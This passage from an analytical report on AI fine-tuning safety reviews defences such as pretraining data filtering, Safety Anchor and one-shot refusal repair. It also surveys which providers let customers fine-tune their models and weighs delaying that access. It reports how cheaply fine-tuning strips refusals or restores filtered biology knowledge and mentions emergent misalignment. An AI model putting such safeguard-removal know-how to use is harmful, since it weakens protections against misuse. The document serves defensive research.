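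O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) left that method out of their comparison in *Deep Ignorance*. They considered it expensive and delicate, and other researchers had since found that it struggled to resist fine-tuning and made models less fluent. Several other published defences have also failed under stronger testing. According to *Deep Ignorance*, further training could consistently undo existing methods within several hundred steps (updates of the weights).

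Researchers suspect that training a finished model rarely changes its underlying knowledge deeply. If so, a safeguard added this way mostly hides what the model knows, and later training only has to uncover it. Password-locked models behaved similarly, often recovering their hidden skills after a single demonstration.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of pretraining

If a model never learned something, later training has to teach it from the beginning. O'Brien and colleagues tested this idea by pretraining language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They tried to keep the models from learning "proxy" knowledge, biology that is not itself dangerous but overlaps with what someone would need to know to make a biological weapon.

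Their software first searched every document for a list of terms. About 92% of documents contained too few of these terms to need a closer look. A small classifier, trained partly on expert-labelled documents, could then judge the rest. The strictest filter skipped the classifier and dropped everything the search had flagged, which was 8.4% of documents in the main stage of pretraining. The classifier added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

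On the standard multiple-choice test of this knowledge, always picking the longest answer would score 46%, while guessing among the four options would score 25%. So the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never saw the options side by side, and the filtered models scored at about chance on it. The filtered models' scores on general knowledge, common sense and reading did not noticeably fall.

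The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models with post-training safeguards. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text did not restore the knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that trains a finished model to scramble its internal activity on dangerous subjects.

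That is a large improvement on earlier defences, but 305 million tokens is only about 0.06% of the tokens used in pretraining. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) gives the same figure for the training needed to recover the lost performance, and puts the cost of reversing the safeguard at less than $100. This estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable data and knows how to fine-tune a model.

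However carefully the training documents are filtered, a model can still use dangerous information if somebody puts it in the prompt or a search tool retrieves it. Adding circuit breaking made such information harder to use, but no combination of safeguards that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood fine-tuning and supplied documents together. Filtering also seems to work better for withholding facts than for preventing harmful behaviour. Earlier studies that filtered out toxic text did not consistently produce models that were harder to misuse, perhaps because being abusive takes no specialist knowledge. A model that has never read about pathogens may still help with fraud or harassment, so it also needs to refuse such requests.

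The researchers also tried adding false information about dangerous biology, hoping to make the truth harder to learn. This did not clearly improve on filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the test. The researchers suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

### More precise filters

Removing whole documents from the training data discards harmless text along with the dangerous parts. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead, using medical knowledge as a safe stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They either left the medical tokens in the model's input without training it to predict them, or replaced them with a placeholder. For the same loss of medical knowledge, token filtering reduced the model's knowledge of biology less than document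 filtering did.

The effect of filtering grew with model size, across models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. With placeholders, the largest model predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. With document filtering, the fraction was about one thirtieth. These ratios measure how little the models learned initially, not how well the filtering survives fine-tuning. Rathi and Radford found filtering ten times as robust to fine-tuning as a leading method for removing knowledge after training.

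In these experiments, token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did. This is evidence against the worry that filtering leaves a model unable to refuse requests because it doesn't understand them.

Filters at AI companies may be less thorough. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data of Anthropic models. This cut the models' margin above random guessing on a test of harmful abilities by 33%, without reducing useful ones. For example, if guessing scored 25% and an unfiltered model scored 55%, the filtered model would score about 45%.

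A closed provider has more ways to use a filter than a publisher of open weights. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the provider could give trusted users a database of the material removed from the training data, since a filtered model can still use documents in its prompt. Another approach concentrates the dangerous knowledge in a small part of the weights during pretraining. The developer can then delete that part to make a public version and keep the complete model for vetted users.

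### Filtering in protein models

Developers of open-weight biology models have relied on filtering pretraining data more than on any other safeguard. According to AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), some have cited it to justify releasing their weights. Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI, tested how well filtering lasts in ESM-2, a family of models trained to predict hidden amino acids in protein sequences.

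The researchers pretrained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on about 315 billion tokens each. Some models were trained on all the data, and others on data that excluded all viruses or narrower groups of viruses. One test compared the models' predictions of how mutations affect a protein with laboratory measurements, using a correlation where 1 is a perfect ranking. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering and by only 0.071 with all viral proteins removed. On other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 in both cases.

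The filter was therefore selective, and it had more effect on larger models. In the largest model, however, most of the loss on this test came from one family of viruses, the only family for which the researchers could be confident of any loss.

Fine-tuning on the kind of data the filter had excluded restored performance at every model size. Fully restoring the ability to predict hidden amino acids took at most 4.6 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations) at 650 million parameters and between 14 and 24 exaFLOPs at 3 billion. For the largest model, that much computing costs $47 to $79. Pretraining the same model would cost roughly $19,000 at the same prices, using the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token. Undoing the filter therefore cost less than half a percent as much as pretraining.

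The larger models improved faster with each step, but they had more to recover and so needed more training. Maiwald and colleagues think the amount of training required could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. But the trend is uncertain because they used a single architecture and trained only one model for each combination of size and filter. They also trained their models for fewer steps than the original ESM-2 models, and they expect longer training to increase the filter's effect. Their tests measured prediction, which is only loosely related to the ability to cause harm.

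Encyclopedia text did not restore the language models' missing knowledge, but the protein models regained part of their lost ability from fine-tuning on data that the filter had allowed, so this kind of safeguard could be damaged by accident. The two findings don't contradict each other, because the protein data was much closer to the excluded subject than an encyclopedia is to specialist biology.

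AISI calls filtering "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". The cost estimates leave out finding and preparing the data, which is reasonable for proteins because most of the data is in public databases. Finding scarce or secret data for other subjects could cost far more than the computing. Maiwald and colleagues suggest also controlling access to the most sensitive data, since their models needed examples from a virus family to predict its proteins well. Expertise may be a weaker barrier than it used to be. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that filtering slows or deters people rather than stopping them, and that language models can help them undo it.

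### Holding refusals in place during training

A host can build a safeguard into the training objective. In an experiment by Qi, Panda and colleagues, limiting how far the first five tokens of an answer could drift preserved most of Llama 2's refusals. *Safety Anchor* (Lu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) constrains the model's internal activity just before it starts to answer.

At that point, the last layer of the model produces a list of numbers, or vector, h. The score of each possible next token t is the product of h with that token's own fixed vector:

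$$z_t = h^{\top} w_t$$

If h stays the same, the model's first token stays the same too, however much the rest of the network has changed. Before fine-tuning, the host runs a few dangerous requests (the "anchors") through the original model and stores h for each. It then trains on the customer's data with an added penalty:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left\lVert h_\theta(x_k) - h_0(x_k)\right\rVert^2$$

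Here x₁ to x_K are the anchors, h₀ is the stored vector, h_θ is the vector from the model in training, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The host doesn't need to read the customer's data or decide whether it is harmful. The method also fits Cao and colleagues' finding that, after harmless fine-tuning, the gap between harmful and harmless requests shrinks at the last token before the answer.

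Lu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on four tasks (judging sentiment, sorting news, solving maths problems and following general instructions), with harmful examples making up a tenth of the data. Without a defence, the model gave harmful answers to an average of 70.7% of dangerous requests. Eight anchors reduced this to 5.7%, the method of Qi, Panda and colleagues to 25.1%, and three other defences to between 52% and 63%. The average task score was 78.2 with the anchors and 78.1 with ordinary training, and the penalty increased computation by about 7%.

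Even a single anchor, chosen at random, cut the rate on the sentiment task from 67.8% to about 6%. This seems to work because the model represents harmful requests in similar ways. The vectors for harmful requests not used as anchors were much closer to the anchor than the vectors for harmless requests were. However, making the penalty very strong, by raising λ from 50 to 200, lowered accuracy on the sentiment task from 94.2% to 92.9%.

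The protection also lasted through 50 passes over the data, whereas some of the other defences failed by the fifth. But the anchors, the harmful training examples and the test requests all came from separate parts of one collection, so the method might do worse against other kinds of harm. Lu and colleagues note that the method can only preserve refusals the model already has, and does not stop prompts that get around them. There is also little reason to expect it to prevent emergent misalignment, since models with that fault often still refuse dangerous requests.

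### Repairing a model afterwards

A host can also let the customer's training run normally and restore the refusals at the end. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, looked for the smallest set of safety examples that would do this. They started with 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, and searched for a subset S that would minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{harmful}}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi_S) + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{task}}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ft}}\,\|\,\pi_S)$$

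where π₀ is the original model, π_ft is the customer's fine-tuned model and π_S is the result of further SFT on S. The first term makes the repaired model answer harmful requests as the original did. The second keeps its answers on the customer's task close to those of the fine-tuned model. The full objective also has a small term that stabilises the search.

One example was enough. It paired a general request for help getting past security checks with a refusal. The table shows the share of harmful requests that three open-weight models complied with before and after ten passes over this example.

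| Model | Original | After 100 harmful examples | Repaired | After harmless database training | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% | 18.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% | 34.5% | 17.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% | 27.0% | 9.7% |

All three models ended up somewhat safer than they had started, but Mistral still complied with about one harmful request in six. The repair can't be expected to give a model much better refusals than its developer gave it. Scores on the task of writing database queries fell by at most 0.2 points.

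The researchers also repaired GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's service, which required at least ten examples. Training on the database task had raised the model's compliance rate from 0% to 12.4%, and the repair returned it to 0%. The model's score on the database task fell from 100.0 to 99.8, and its general-knowledge score hardly changed. On Llama 2, the repair took a minute or two of computing, while the only other method that fully restored that model's refusals took almost two and a half hours.

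After the researchers repaired a badly damaged Llama 2 with a refusal about malware, it still complied with 16.4% of harmful requests, compared with at most 0.3% when they used any of three broader examples. Using more examples added little safety and made the models worse at their tasks.

Zhang and colleagues explain the result by analyzing the gradient from a safety example. In Llama 3.1, 20 directions accounted for 92% of this gradient by their measure, and the gradient from one general refusal pointed in much the same direction as the average over the whole safety set. Different refusals therefore push the weights in similar directions, so one example can replace many. The result is consistent with evidence that damaged models can still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

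Refusals this easy to restore are probably just as easy to remove again, so the repair suits a host that controls the last step of training. The host would also want to check that the repaired model doesn't refuse too much, because scores on database queries and general knowledge would not show whether it had started refusing innocent questions about computer security.

### Testing a claim of durability

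No safeguard in a set of weights can survive unlimited training, since somebody with enough data and computing power could train a new model. A useful claim should therefore specify how much training the safeguard withstood and what happened at each stage. A test that stops after a few hundred steps is weak evidence about an attacker who can run ten thousand. Tests also need a good comparison. Maiwald and colleagues counted a filtered model as recovered only when it matched an unfiltered model of the same size and training, which showed how much ability the filter had removed. Without the unfiltered model, a rise in scores after fine-tuning could be new learning that has little to do with the filter.

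Tests should also vary the fine-tuning data. A safeguard may withstand training on openly harmful examples but fail after training on ordinary instructions or permitted material on a related subject, both of which customers will use without meaning any harm.

Each test needs several random seeds, because safety scores can differ greatly between training runs on identical data. The average and the spread both matter for a hosted service, but the worst result matters most for open weights, since an attacker can try repeatedly and keep the most successful copy. O'Brien and colleagues averaged four fine-tuning runs for each model, too few to find rare failures.

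Testers should also report the cost of undoing the safeguard, both in money and as a share of the cost of training the model:

$$\text{relative cost} = \frac{\text{computing needed to restore the ability}}{\text{computing used in pretraining}}$$

The relative cost measures how much of the work of building a model the safeguard forces an attacker to repeat. For the largest protein model, it was between 0.25% and 0.42%. The absolute cost determines who could afford the attack. A few dozen dollars would deter hardly anyone who had the data and the skill, and certainly not the attacker with a budget of millions that OpenAI imagined when it tested gpt-oss.

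Finally, a test of usefulness should include subjects close to the one the safeguard covers, where the model's abilities are most likely to suffer. A filter that removed all biology, for example, would be very hard to undo but would also make the model useless to a medical student. For this reason, O'Brien and colleagues scored ordinary school and college biology separately from other subjects.

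## Which models may customers fine-tune, and what reasons were given for the limits?

Providers also control fine-tuning by choosing which models to offer. A company might withhold a model because it thinks customers would make it unsafe. It might also do so because training gives poor results, few customers want to fine-tune it, or the company could earn more by using the hardware for something else. Customers see the same restriction whatever the reason, so it is much easier to establish when customers could fine-tune a model than why access was limited.

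### OpenAI's models from GPT-3 to GPT-5

OpenAI at first let every customer fine-tune its leading language model, GPT-3. It opened fine-tuning to all users of its API in December 2021, with no application required. Fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo followed in August 2023, five months after OpenAI released the more capable GPT-4. OpenAI screened the training data for GPT-3.5 Turbo and said it did so to preserve the model's safety features. By April 2024, according to OpenAI, thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models through the service.

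GPT-4 was the first model that customers had to apply to fine-tune. In November 2023 OpenAI said that GPT-4 needed more work than GPT-3.5 to improve meaningfully through fine-tuning, and that it would invite active users of GPT-3.5 fine-tuning to apply as "quality and safety" improved. This is the clearest safety reason on record for limiting the fine-tuning of a particular model. But OpenAI also cited quality and set no standard for either, so outsiders cannot tell which one led it to limit access.

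OpenAI was much less cautious with GPT-4o. It let all paying developers fine-tune the model in August 2024, three months after releasing it. OpenAI said this was one of the features developers had requested most, and gave every organisation a million free training tokens a day until 23 September. Evidently it no longer thought quality or safety justified stopping most customers from fine-tuning its main model, at least with automatic checks in place.

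OpenAI introduced reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) as a research programme in December 2024. In May 2025 it opened RFT to verified organisations, but only on o4-mini, a small reasoning model. The larger o3, released the same day as o4-mini, was not available for RFT. Maginative's *OpenAI Brings Reinforcement Fine-Tuning and GPT-4.1 Nano Fine-Tuning in the API* reports that OpenAI opened supervised fine-tuning (SFT) of GPT-4.1 nano at the same time to customers on any paid tier. The stricter rule for RFT might reflect a worry about misuse, but OpenAI has also required verification for products unrelated to fine-tuning.

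OpenAI offered GPT-5 for fine-tuning only privately. OpenAI's *Introducing AgentKit* (October 2025) announced that reinforcement fine-tuning for GPT-5 was in private beta and that the company was refining it with "dozens of customers" before a wider release. The beta had features for training agents, including a way to teach the model when to call which tool. In May 2026, Microsoft still listed GPT-5 as a private preview on Azure and warned customers that their subscription might not include it.

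The wider release never came, and OpenAI began closing its fine-tuning service seven months after announcing the beta. GPT-5 is due to shut down on 11 December 2026. There is no sign that OpenAI offered a GPT-6 model to the public for fine-tuning. It had already said in May 2026 that it would add no new models to the service, though it could have made private arrangements with selected customers.

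| Date | Model | Who could fine-tune it |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | GPT-3 | All API customers |
| August 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | All API customers, with screened data |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 | Selected applicants |
| August 2024 | GPT-4o | All paying developers |
| May 2025 | o4-mini (RFT) | Verified organisations |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 (RFT) | Dozens of customers in a private beta |

### The end of OpenAI's service

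On 7 May 2026 OpenAI told developers that it was winding down self-serve fine-tuning, and organisations that had never run a job lost access that day. On 2 July it excluded organisations that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Under OpenAI's timetable, the remaining customers will no longer be able to create new jobs from 6 January 2027.

Customers can keep using a fine-tuned model only until OpenAI retires the model they started from. The August 2026 version of OpenAI's *Deprecations*, its list of planned retirements, set 23 October as the last day for o4-mini, GPT-4.1 nano, and fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Because o4-mini was the only model the public could train with reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT), public RFT at OpenAI effectively ended on that date, about ten weeks before the official deadline for new jobs.

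GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions will shut down on 14 January 2027, along with every model fine-tuned from them. A customer who fine-tunes GPT-4.1 mini just before the training deadline will therefore have about a week to use the result. OpenAI says some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date.

Customers also had less warning than they might have expected. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer worried that they had wasted money on fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini models. Someone replied that OpenAI had not yet set a date for GPT-4.1 and would probably give six months' notice. Six months is also the minimum notice under OpenAI's policy for generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. OpenAI gave notice on 14 October,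 three months before the shutdown. It cited no safety or compliance concern and didn't explain the shorter notice.

OpenAI advised owners of fine-tuned GPT-4.1 nano models to move to GPT-5.4 nano, which its SFT guide doesn't list as available for fine-tuning. On 1 October 2026, three weeks before the GPT-4.1 nano models were due to shut down, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.4 nano would shut down on 1 April 2027. A business that followed the advice would have to replace its model twice in about six months and retest its prompts each time.

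### Why OpenAI closed it

OpenAI explained the decision in an email to developers. The fullest public account is Sawers (2026), *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, which quotes parts of the email. OpenAI wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 were much better at following instructions and formats, that prompting had become cheaper and faster, and that it was seeing "fewer use cases that require fine-tuning". OpenAI gives no safety reason in the quoted passages.

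*Deprecations* doesn't either. OpenAI says in the introduction that it retires older models "as we launch safer and more capable models", but this covers all its retirements, including speech and image models. The specific reasons it gives for retiring o4-mini and GPT-4.1 nano are to improve reliability and make it easier for developers to choose a model.

The explanation in the email is believable but incomplete. Better starting models leave less for fine-tuning to improve, and OpenAI can now enforce an output format directly. The explanation applies less well to customers who fine-tune a small model to do one job cheaply at high volume, since a large model that follows instructions well may still cost them more. OpenAI hasn't published figures for fine-tuning demand, so outsiders can't check how far it had fallen. As recently as 2025, one of the company's guides for businesses recommended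 fine-tuning as the "tailored option".

Developers suspected that money or hardware had more to do with it. A customer in another forum thread, *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, guessed that OpenAI wanted to save money. Somebody in the longer thread thought fine-tuning might return once OpenAI had built more data centres and had spare computing power. Neither had inside knowledge, but their guesses are compatible with the email, since a service that fewer customers need is an obvious place to cut costs.

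Sawers also quotes Rinat Abdullin, an AI consultant, who argued that fine-tuning works but is too expensive, risky and slow for both sellers and users. Laurie Voss, of the AI monitoring company Arize, said that a few companies, such as the makers of the coding tools Cursor and Devin, train models more than ever, using their own specialists and hardware. Everyone else, he said, improves the prompts, tools and tests around a model. Arize and Tessl, the company that published Sawers's article, both sell software for this second approach.

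OpenAI probably didn't close fine-tuning on the older models for safety reasons. It had published the weights of gpt-oss, which roughly matched o4-mini and which anyone can retrain without OpenAI's checks. It also let active customers keep training for another eight months, which would be odd if it had considered the service dangerous.

Safety is a more plausible reason for not opening GPT-5 and its successors more widely. OpenAI runs extra checks for biological and chemical misuse on those models, and fine-tuning can weaken refusals. But no public statement connects these concerns to the end of the GPT-5 beta. Poor results, high costs or a lack of interested customers could equally explain it. RFT can be expensive. Microsoft pauses any job on Azure once training and grading have cost $5,000, then lets the customer decide whether to continue.

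### Anthropic and Google

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the broadest comparison of providers, graded nine AI companies using evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. One of its 37 indicators covers how companies protect safeguards from fine-tuning. At that date, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all protected the weights of their best models, and none let the public fine-tune those models.

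| Provider | Open to fine-tuning | Not open |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2026 | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, for active existing customers | GPT-5 (apart from the private beta) and later models |
| Anthropic, December 2026 | Apparently none | Every Claude model |
| Google, June 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite; Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash and Flash-Lite | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Amazon, late 2026 | Nova 2 Lite; Nova Pro, Lite and Micro | Nova 2 Pro |

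Anthropic has been the most restrictive of the three. Customers could fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku, then its smallest model, through Amazon Bedrock, a service through which AWS, Amazon's cloud division, sells access to many companies' models. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) announced general availability on 1 November 2024 and said that no other managed service offered fine-tuning of Claude. In July 2026, Claude 3 Haiku was still the only Claude model listed in AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*.

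Customers can no longer fine-tune even Claude 3 Haiku. According to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, the model became a "legacy" model on 10 March 2026, and AWS doesn't accept new fine-tuning jobs on legacy models. On 10 September AWS shut it down in the only region where customers had been able to fine-tune it. Sawers's May article and the Future of Life Institute's July index still described Claude fine-tuning as available, probably because AWS had left the model on its list.

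AWS says that companies usually retire a model once newer versions are available. That explains the retirement of Claude 3 Haiku, but not why Anthropic hasn't opened a newer model for fine-tuning. The public record doesn't show a decisive reason. Safety is a possible one, given how much Anthropic emphasises it, but so are low demand and a wish to keep hardware for other uses.

Google has gone further in opening its strongest models. In the previous edition of the indicator, from 2025, the Future of Life Institute listed Gemini 2.5 Pro as both Google's flagship and a model that customers could fine-tune. By June 2026 the flagship was Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was missing from the list of tunable models, although customers could fine-tune the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The institute doesn't explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro was missing. Google may have decided to hold back its best model, or it may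 open large models to fine-tuning some time after their release, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

Hosted fine-tuning leaves the provider's filters in place, but it can still remove most of a model's refusals, as Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed with GPT-3.5 Turbo on OpenAI's own service. The Future of Life Institute, which records "safety mitigations" for both Google's and Anthropic's services, is therefore too generous in reasoning that hosted fine-tuning preserves a model's core safety guardrails. This part of its index also relies on what companies publish. If a company publishes nothing about fine-tuning its best models, the Institute treats them as unavailable, so it can miss a private programme like the one for GPT-5.

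### Amazon's models and open-weight models

Amazon has been widening access to its Nova models, while OpenAI has been closing its fine-tuning service. Customers can train Nova 2 Lite with supervised fine-tuning, according to AWS's *Announcing Amazon Nova 2 foundation models now available in Amazon Bedrock* (2025). They can also train it with reinforcement fine-tuning on up to 20,000 prompts, according to AWS's *Fine-tune Amazon Nova models with reinforcement fine-tuning*. The July list did not include the more capable Nova 2 Pro, which AWS recommends for complex tasks.

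Amazon also sells Nova Forge, which allows deeper customisation. Reddit used it to build a moderation system by combining its own data with a Nova model. VentureBeat reported that Nova Forge worked only with Nova models and that AWS had no plans at the time to include other companies' open models. This limit seems likely to have a commercial motive, since a business that has built its system on Nova has a reason to stay with Amazon.

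Other companies' models on Bedrock have become harder to fine-tune, mostly because AWS has retired older ones. AWS's July list included 12 language models: four Nova models, seven of Meta's Llama models and Claude 3 Haiku. Five of the eight non-Nova models had already closed to new jobs by then. By 30 September every Llama model on the list had become a legacy model or shut down, so AWS was accepting new jobs only on the four Nova models. AWS's rules ended fine-tuning when it retired the models, so this could happen without anyone deciding that fine-tuning Llama was too risky or unprofitable.

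AWS offers newer open-weight models separately. In February 2026 it added RFT for Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b (*Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models with OpenAI-compatible APIs*, AWS, 2026). Customers can write their own graders or use a language model as the judge, and can inspect versions of the model saved partway through training. A business that OpenAI has turned away can therefore still use RFT on an OpenAI model on Amazon's servers, though gpt-oss-20b is the smaller of the two gpt-oss models.

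Services such as Thinking Machines' Tinker also rely mainly on open-weight models, so which models their customers can choose depends largely on which weights developers publish. According to the Future of Life Institute, in June 2026 DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral were publishing the weights of their best models without tamper-resistant safeguards. Alibaba published the weights of many Qwen models but kept its strongest one closed.

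Meta has become more restrictive. The 2025 edition of the indicator listed Llama 4 Maverick, whose weights anyone could download, as Meta's frontier model. In the 2026 edition, Meta's leading model was Muse Spark, whose weights the company keeps private, and the index lists no hosted service for fine-tuning it. Businesses can still train the older Llama models on their own hardware, no matter what Meta or AWS retires.

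## Should fine-tuning access wait until safety work is done?

AI companies have seldom given safety as their reason for limiting fine-tuning, but there is a safety argument for doing so. Applied to a strong closed model, it has four premises:

1. Fine-tuning can undo a model's safeguards or add dangerous skills.
2. Providers' current checks miss some abuse.
3. A provider can widen hosted access later, but nobody can recall weights after their release.
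4. Waiting costs less than the harm it would prevent.

If all four are true, the provider should keep fine-tuning closed until better safeguards are ready. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, come close to this view. They expect that governments will have to make the original developers reduce the risks from later modification, for example by restricting what customers can change. But they don't recommend a general delay, and they warn that such rules could make developers too restrictive.

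In the Stanford HAI policy brief *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), the researchers who measured the loss of refusals in GPT-3.5 Turbo called fine-tuning features "fundamentally at odds" with a model's guardrails. They still advised policymakers to focus on how people use modified models, and on sharing information and reducing risk, rather than on whether a model is open or closed.

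Supporters of open weights reject the argument for delay more completely, since anyone can fine-tune a model they have downloaded. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access, lists NVIDIA, Meta and Hugging Face as supporters of open weights, and Anthropic and OpenAI as companies that favour closed frontier models. It also cites a 2024 report by the NTIA, a US government agency, which found that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights but recommended that the government prepare to monitor models and act as they improved. Meta's position has since become less clear, because it keeps the weights of its leading 2026 model private.

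### How well the premises hold up

The evidence that fine-tuning weakens refusals is strong. But refusals are only one safeguard, and a host can keep its filters running and restore the refusals before it releases the model to the customer. These steps address the loss of refusals fairly well. They don't deal with a customer who teaches the model a dangerous skill or a hidden bias, because there is no evidence that restoring refusals removes either.

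Imperfect checks are not a sufficient reason to close a fine-tuning service. People also get around safeguards with prompts alone, and few would conclude that companies should stop selling access to models. However, a harmful fine-tuning job that the checks miss can do more damage than a harmful prompt they miss, because the customer can use the altered model repeatedly. The number of misses a provider can tolerate depends on what the model can do. It may be high for a small model that sorts support tickets, but it is close to zero for one that could help a novice make a biological weapon.

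The premise about reversibility is much stronger for open weights than for hosted fine-tuning. A provider can withdraw a hosted service, so it could open access first and close it if problems appeared. But it would have to notice the problems, and withdrawing the model wouldn't take back working malware that a customer had already obtained. Stanford HAI argues that fine-tuning through a provider's service brings the risks of closed models much closer to those of open ones. That seems right for refusals, but a provider can still monitor how customers use a hosted model.

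The claim about costs is the hardest to assess. Suppose that waiting T months costs society c a month in lost benefits, and that it lowers the probability of an incident causing harm H by Δ. Waiting is worthwhile if

$$\Delta \cdot H > c \cdot T$$

Suppose a six-month wait costs $20 million a month, or $120 million in total. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company complies with AI laws, includes among its thresholds an incident causing more than $1 billion in damage or losses. The wait would have to lower the probability of a $1 billion incident by 12 percentage points to justify its cost. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. For a $200 billion incident, a reduction of 0.06 percentage points would be enough. No test can measure a probability that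 precisely, so people who agree about the costs of waiting can still reasonably disagree about whether to wait.

The wait itself also has to cause the reduction in harm. If an equally capable open-weight model appears three months into a six-month wait, the remaining three months prevent little harm, by the marginal-risk argument. The wait also helps only if somebody uses the time, for example to improve the checks or fix vulnerable software.

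Waiting "until safety work is done" also sets no limit on T, because safety work has no natural end. OpenAI's 2023 conditions for letting more customers fine-tune GPT-4 had the same flaw. A provider that instead promises to open access once the model passes a named test makes a claim that outsiders can check.

### What waiting costs

Businesses that run a small model at high volume could lose the most if providers withheld fine-tuning access. They can move to open-weight models, but then they may have no provider screening their data or testing the finished model. Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, so closing a hosted service could leave some well-meaning businesses with less safe models than before.

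Safety researchers need access to strong models because some problems hardly appear in weak ones. Emergent misalignment, for example, was common in GPT-4.1 but almost absent in weaker models. Researchers who could fine-tune only weak open-weight models might have missed the effect or thought it unimportant.

Ordinary customer access is a poor substitute for research access, though. OpenAI didn't disclose which training method its service used or what safety measures it added, so Fraser and colleagues couldn't isolate the effect of the training. A training run cost $17.42 on the Alpaca data and $37.95 on Dolly, so they compared repeated runs only on Alpaca. To study fine-tuning properly, researchers would need a documented training method and permission to turn off the added protections, which a provider would have good reason not to offer everyone.

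Evaluators need fine-tuning for a different reason. They test models for dangerous abilities, often before release, and can miss an ability that a little training would bring out. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, divide their access to models into three levels:

- With black-box access, they can only send requests and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's reasoning.
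- With grey-box access, they can also see some internal data, such as the probabilities of tokens.
- With white-box access, they can inspect the whole model and fine-tune it.

Companies often give outside evaluators only black-box access and little time. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, for example, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define "appropriate". Charnock and colleagues interpret the code's "best practice" as black-box access and its "more innovative" processes as white-box access. On that reading, a company could meet the basic standard without letting evaluators fine-tune the model.

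Part of the safety work can't be done without fine-tuning. A company can give evaluators a version of the model that doesn't refuse, but this only lets them test what the model can already do, not what an attacker could teach it. To find out whether it can safely open fine-tuning, the company has to let someone try fine-tuning the model for harm.

Evaluators could leak what they learn about dangerous abilities or weak filters, or misuse a model that doesn't refuse harmful requests. Supervising them also takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these problems with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts, activity logs and confidentiality agreements. A provider could also let evaluators fine-tune a model through an interface that never reveals the weights.

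Finally, delay leaves customisation to a few companies. Williams and colleagues point out that developers of general models are unlikely to have the staff or specialist knowledge to adapt them to every field. A hospital that can't fine-tune the best models has to hope that a developer considers its problem worth solving, or use an open-weight model. Open-weight models are only months behind on general benchmarks, so this is a real disadvantage but probably not a crippling one for most businesses.

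### Arrangements between open access and none

A provider can give some people access while others wait, or allow some kinds of fine-tuning and not others.

| Arrangement | What it helps prevent | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Approved customers only | Abuse by anonymous or previously banned customers | Small organisations may not get in |
| Smaller or older models only | Misuse of abilities that open-weight models don't have yet | Customers build on models that may soon retire |
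| Restricted training methods | Loss of refusals | Customers can still teach new skills |
| Accredited researchers and evaluators only | Misuse by the general public | Businesses get nothing, and somebody has to do the accrediting |
| Stages tied to test results | Opening a model before anyone knows the danger | Tests can miss what a skilled attacker could do |

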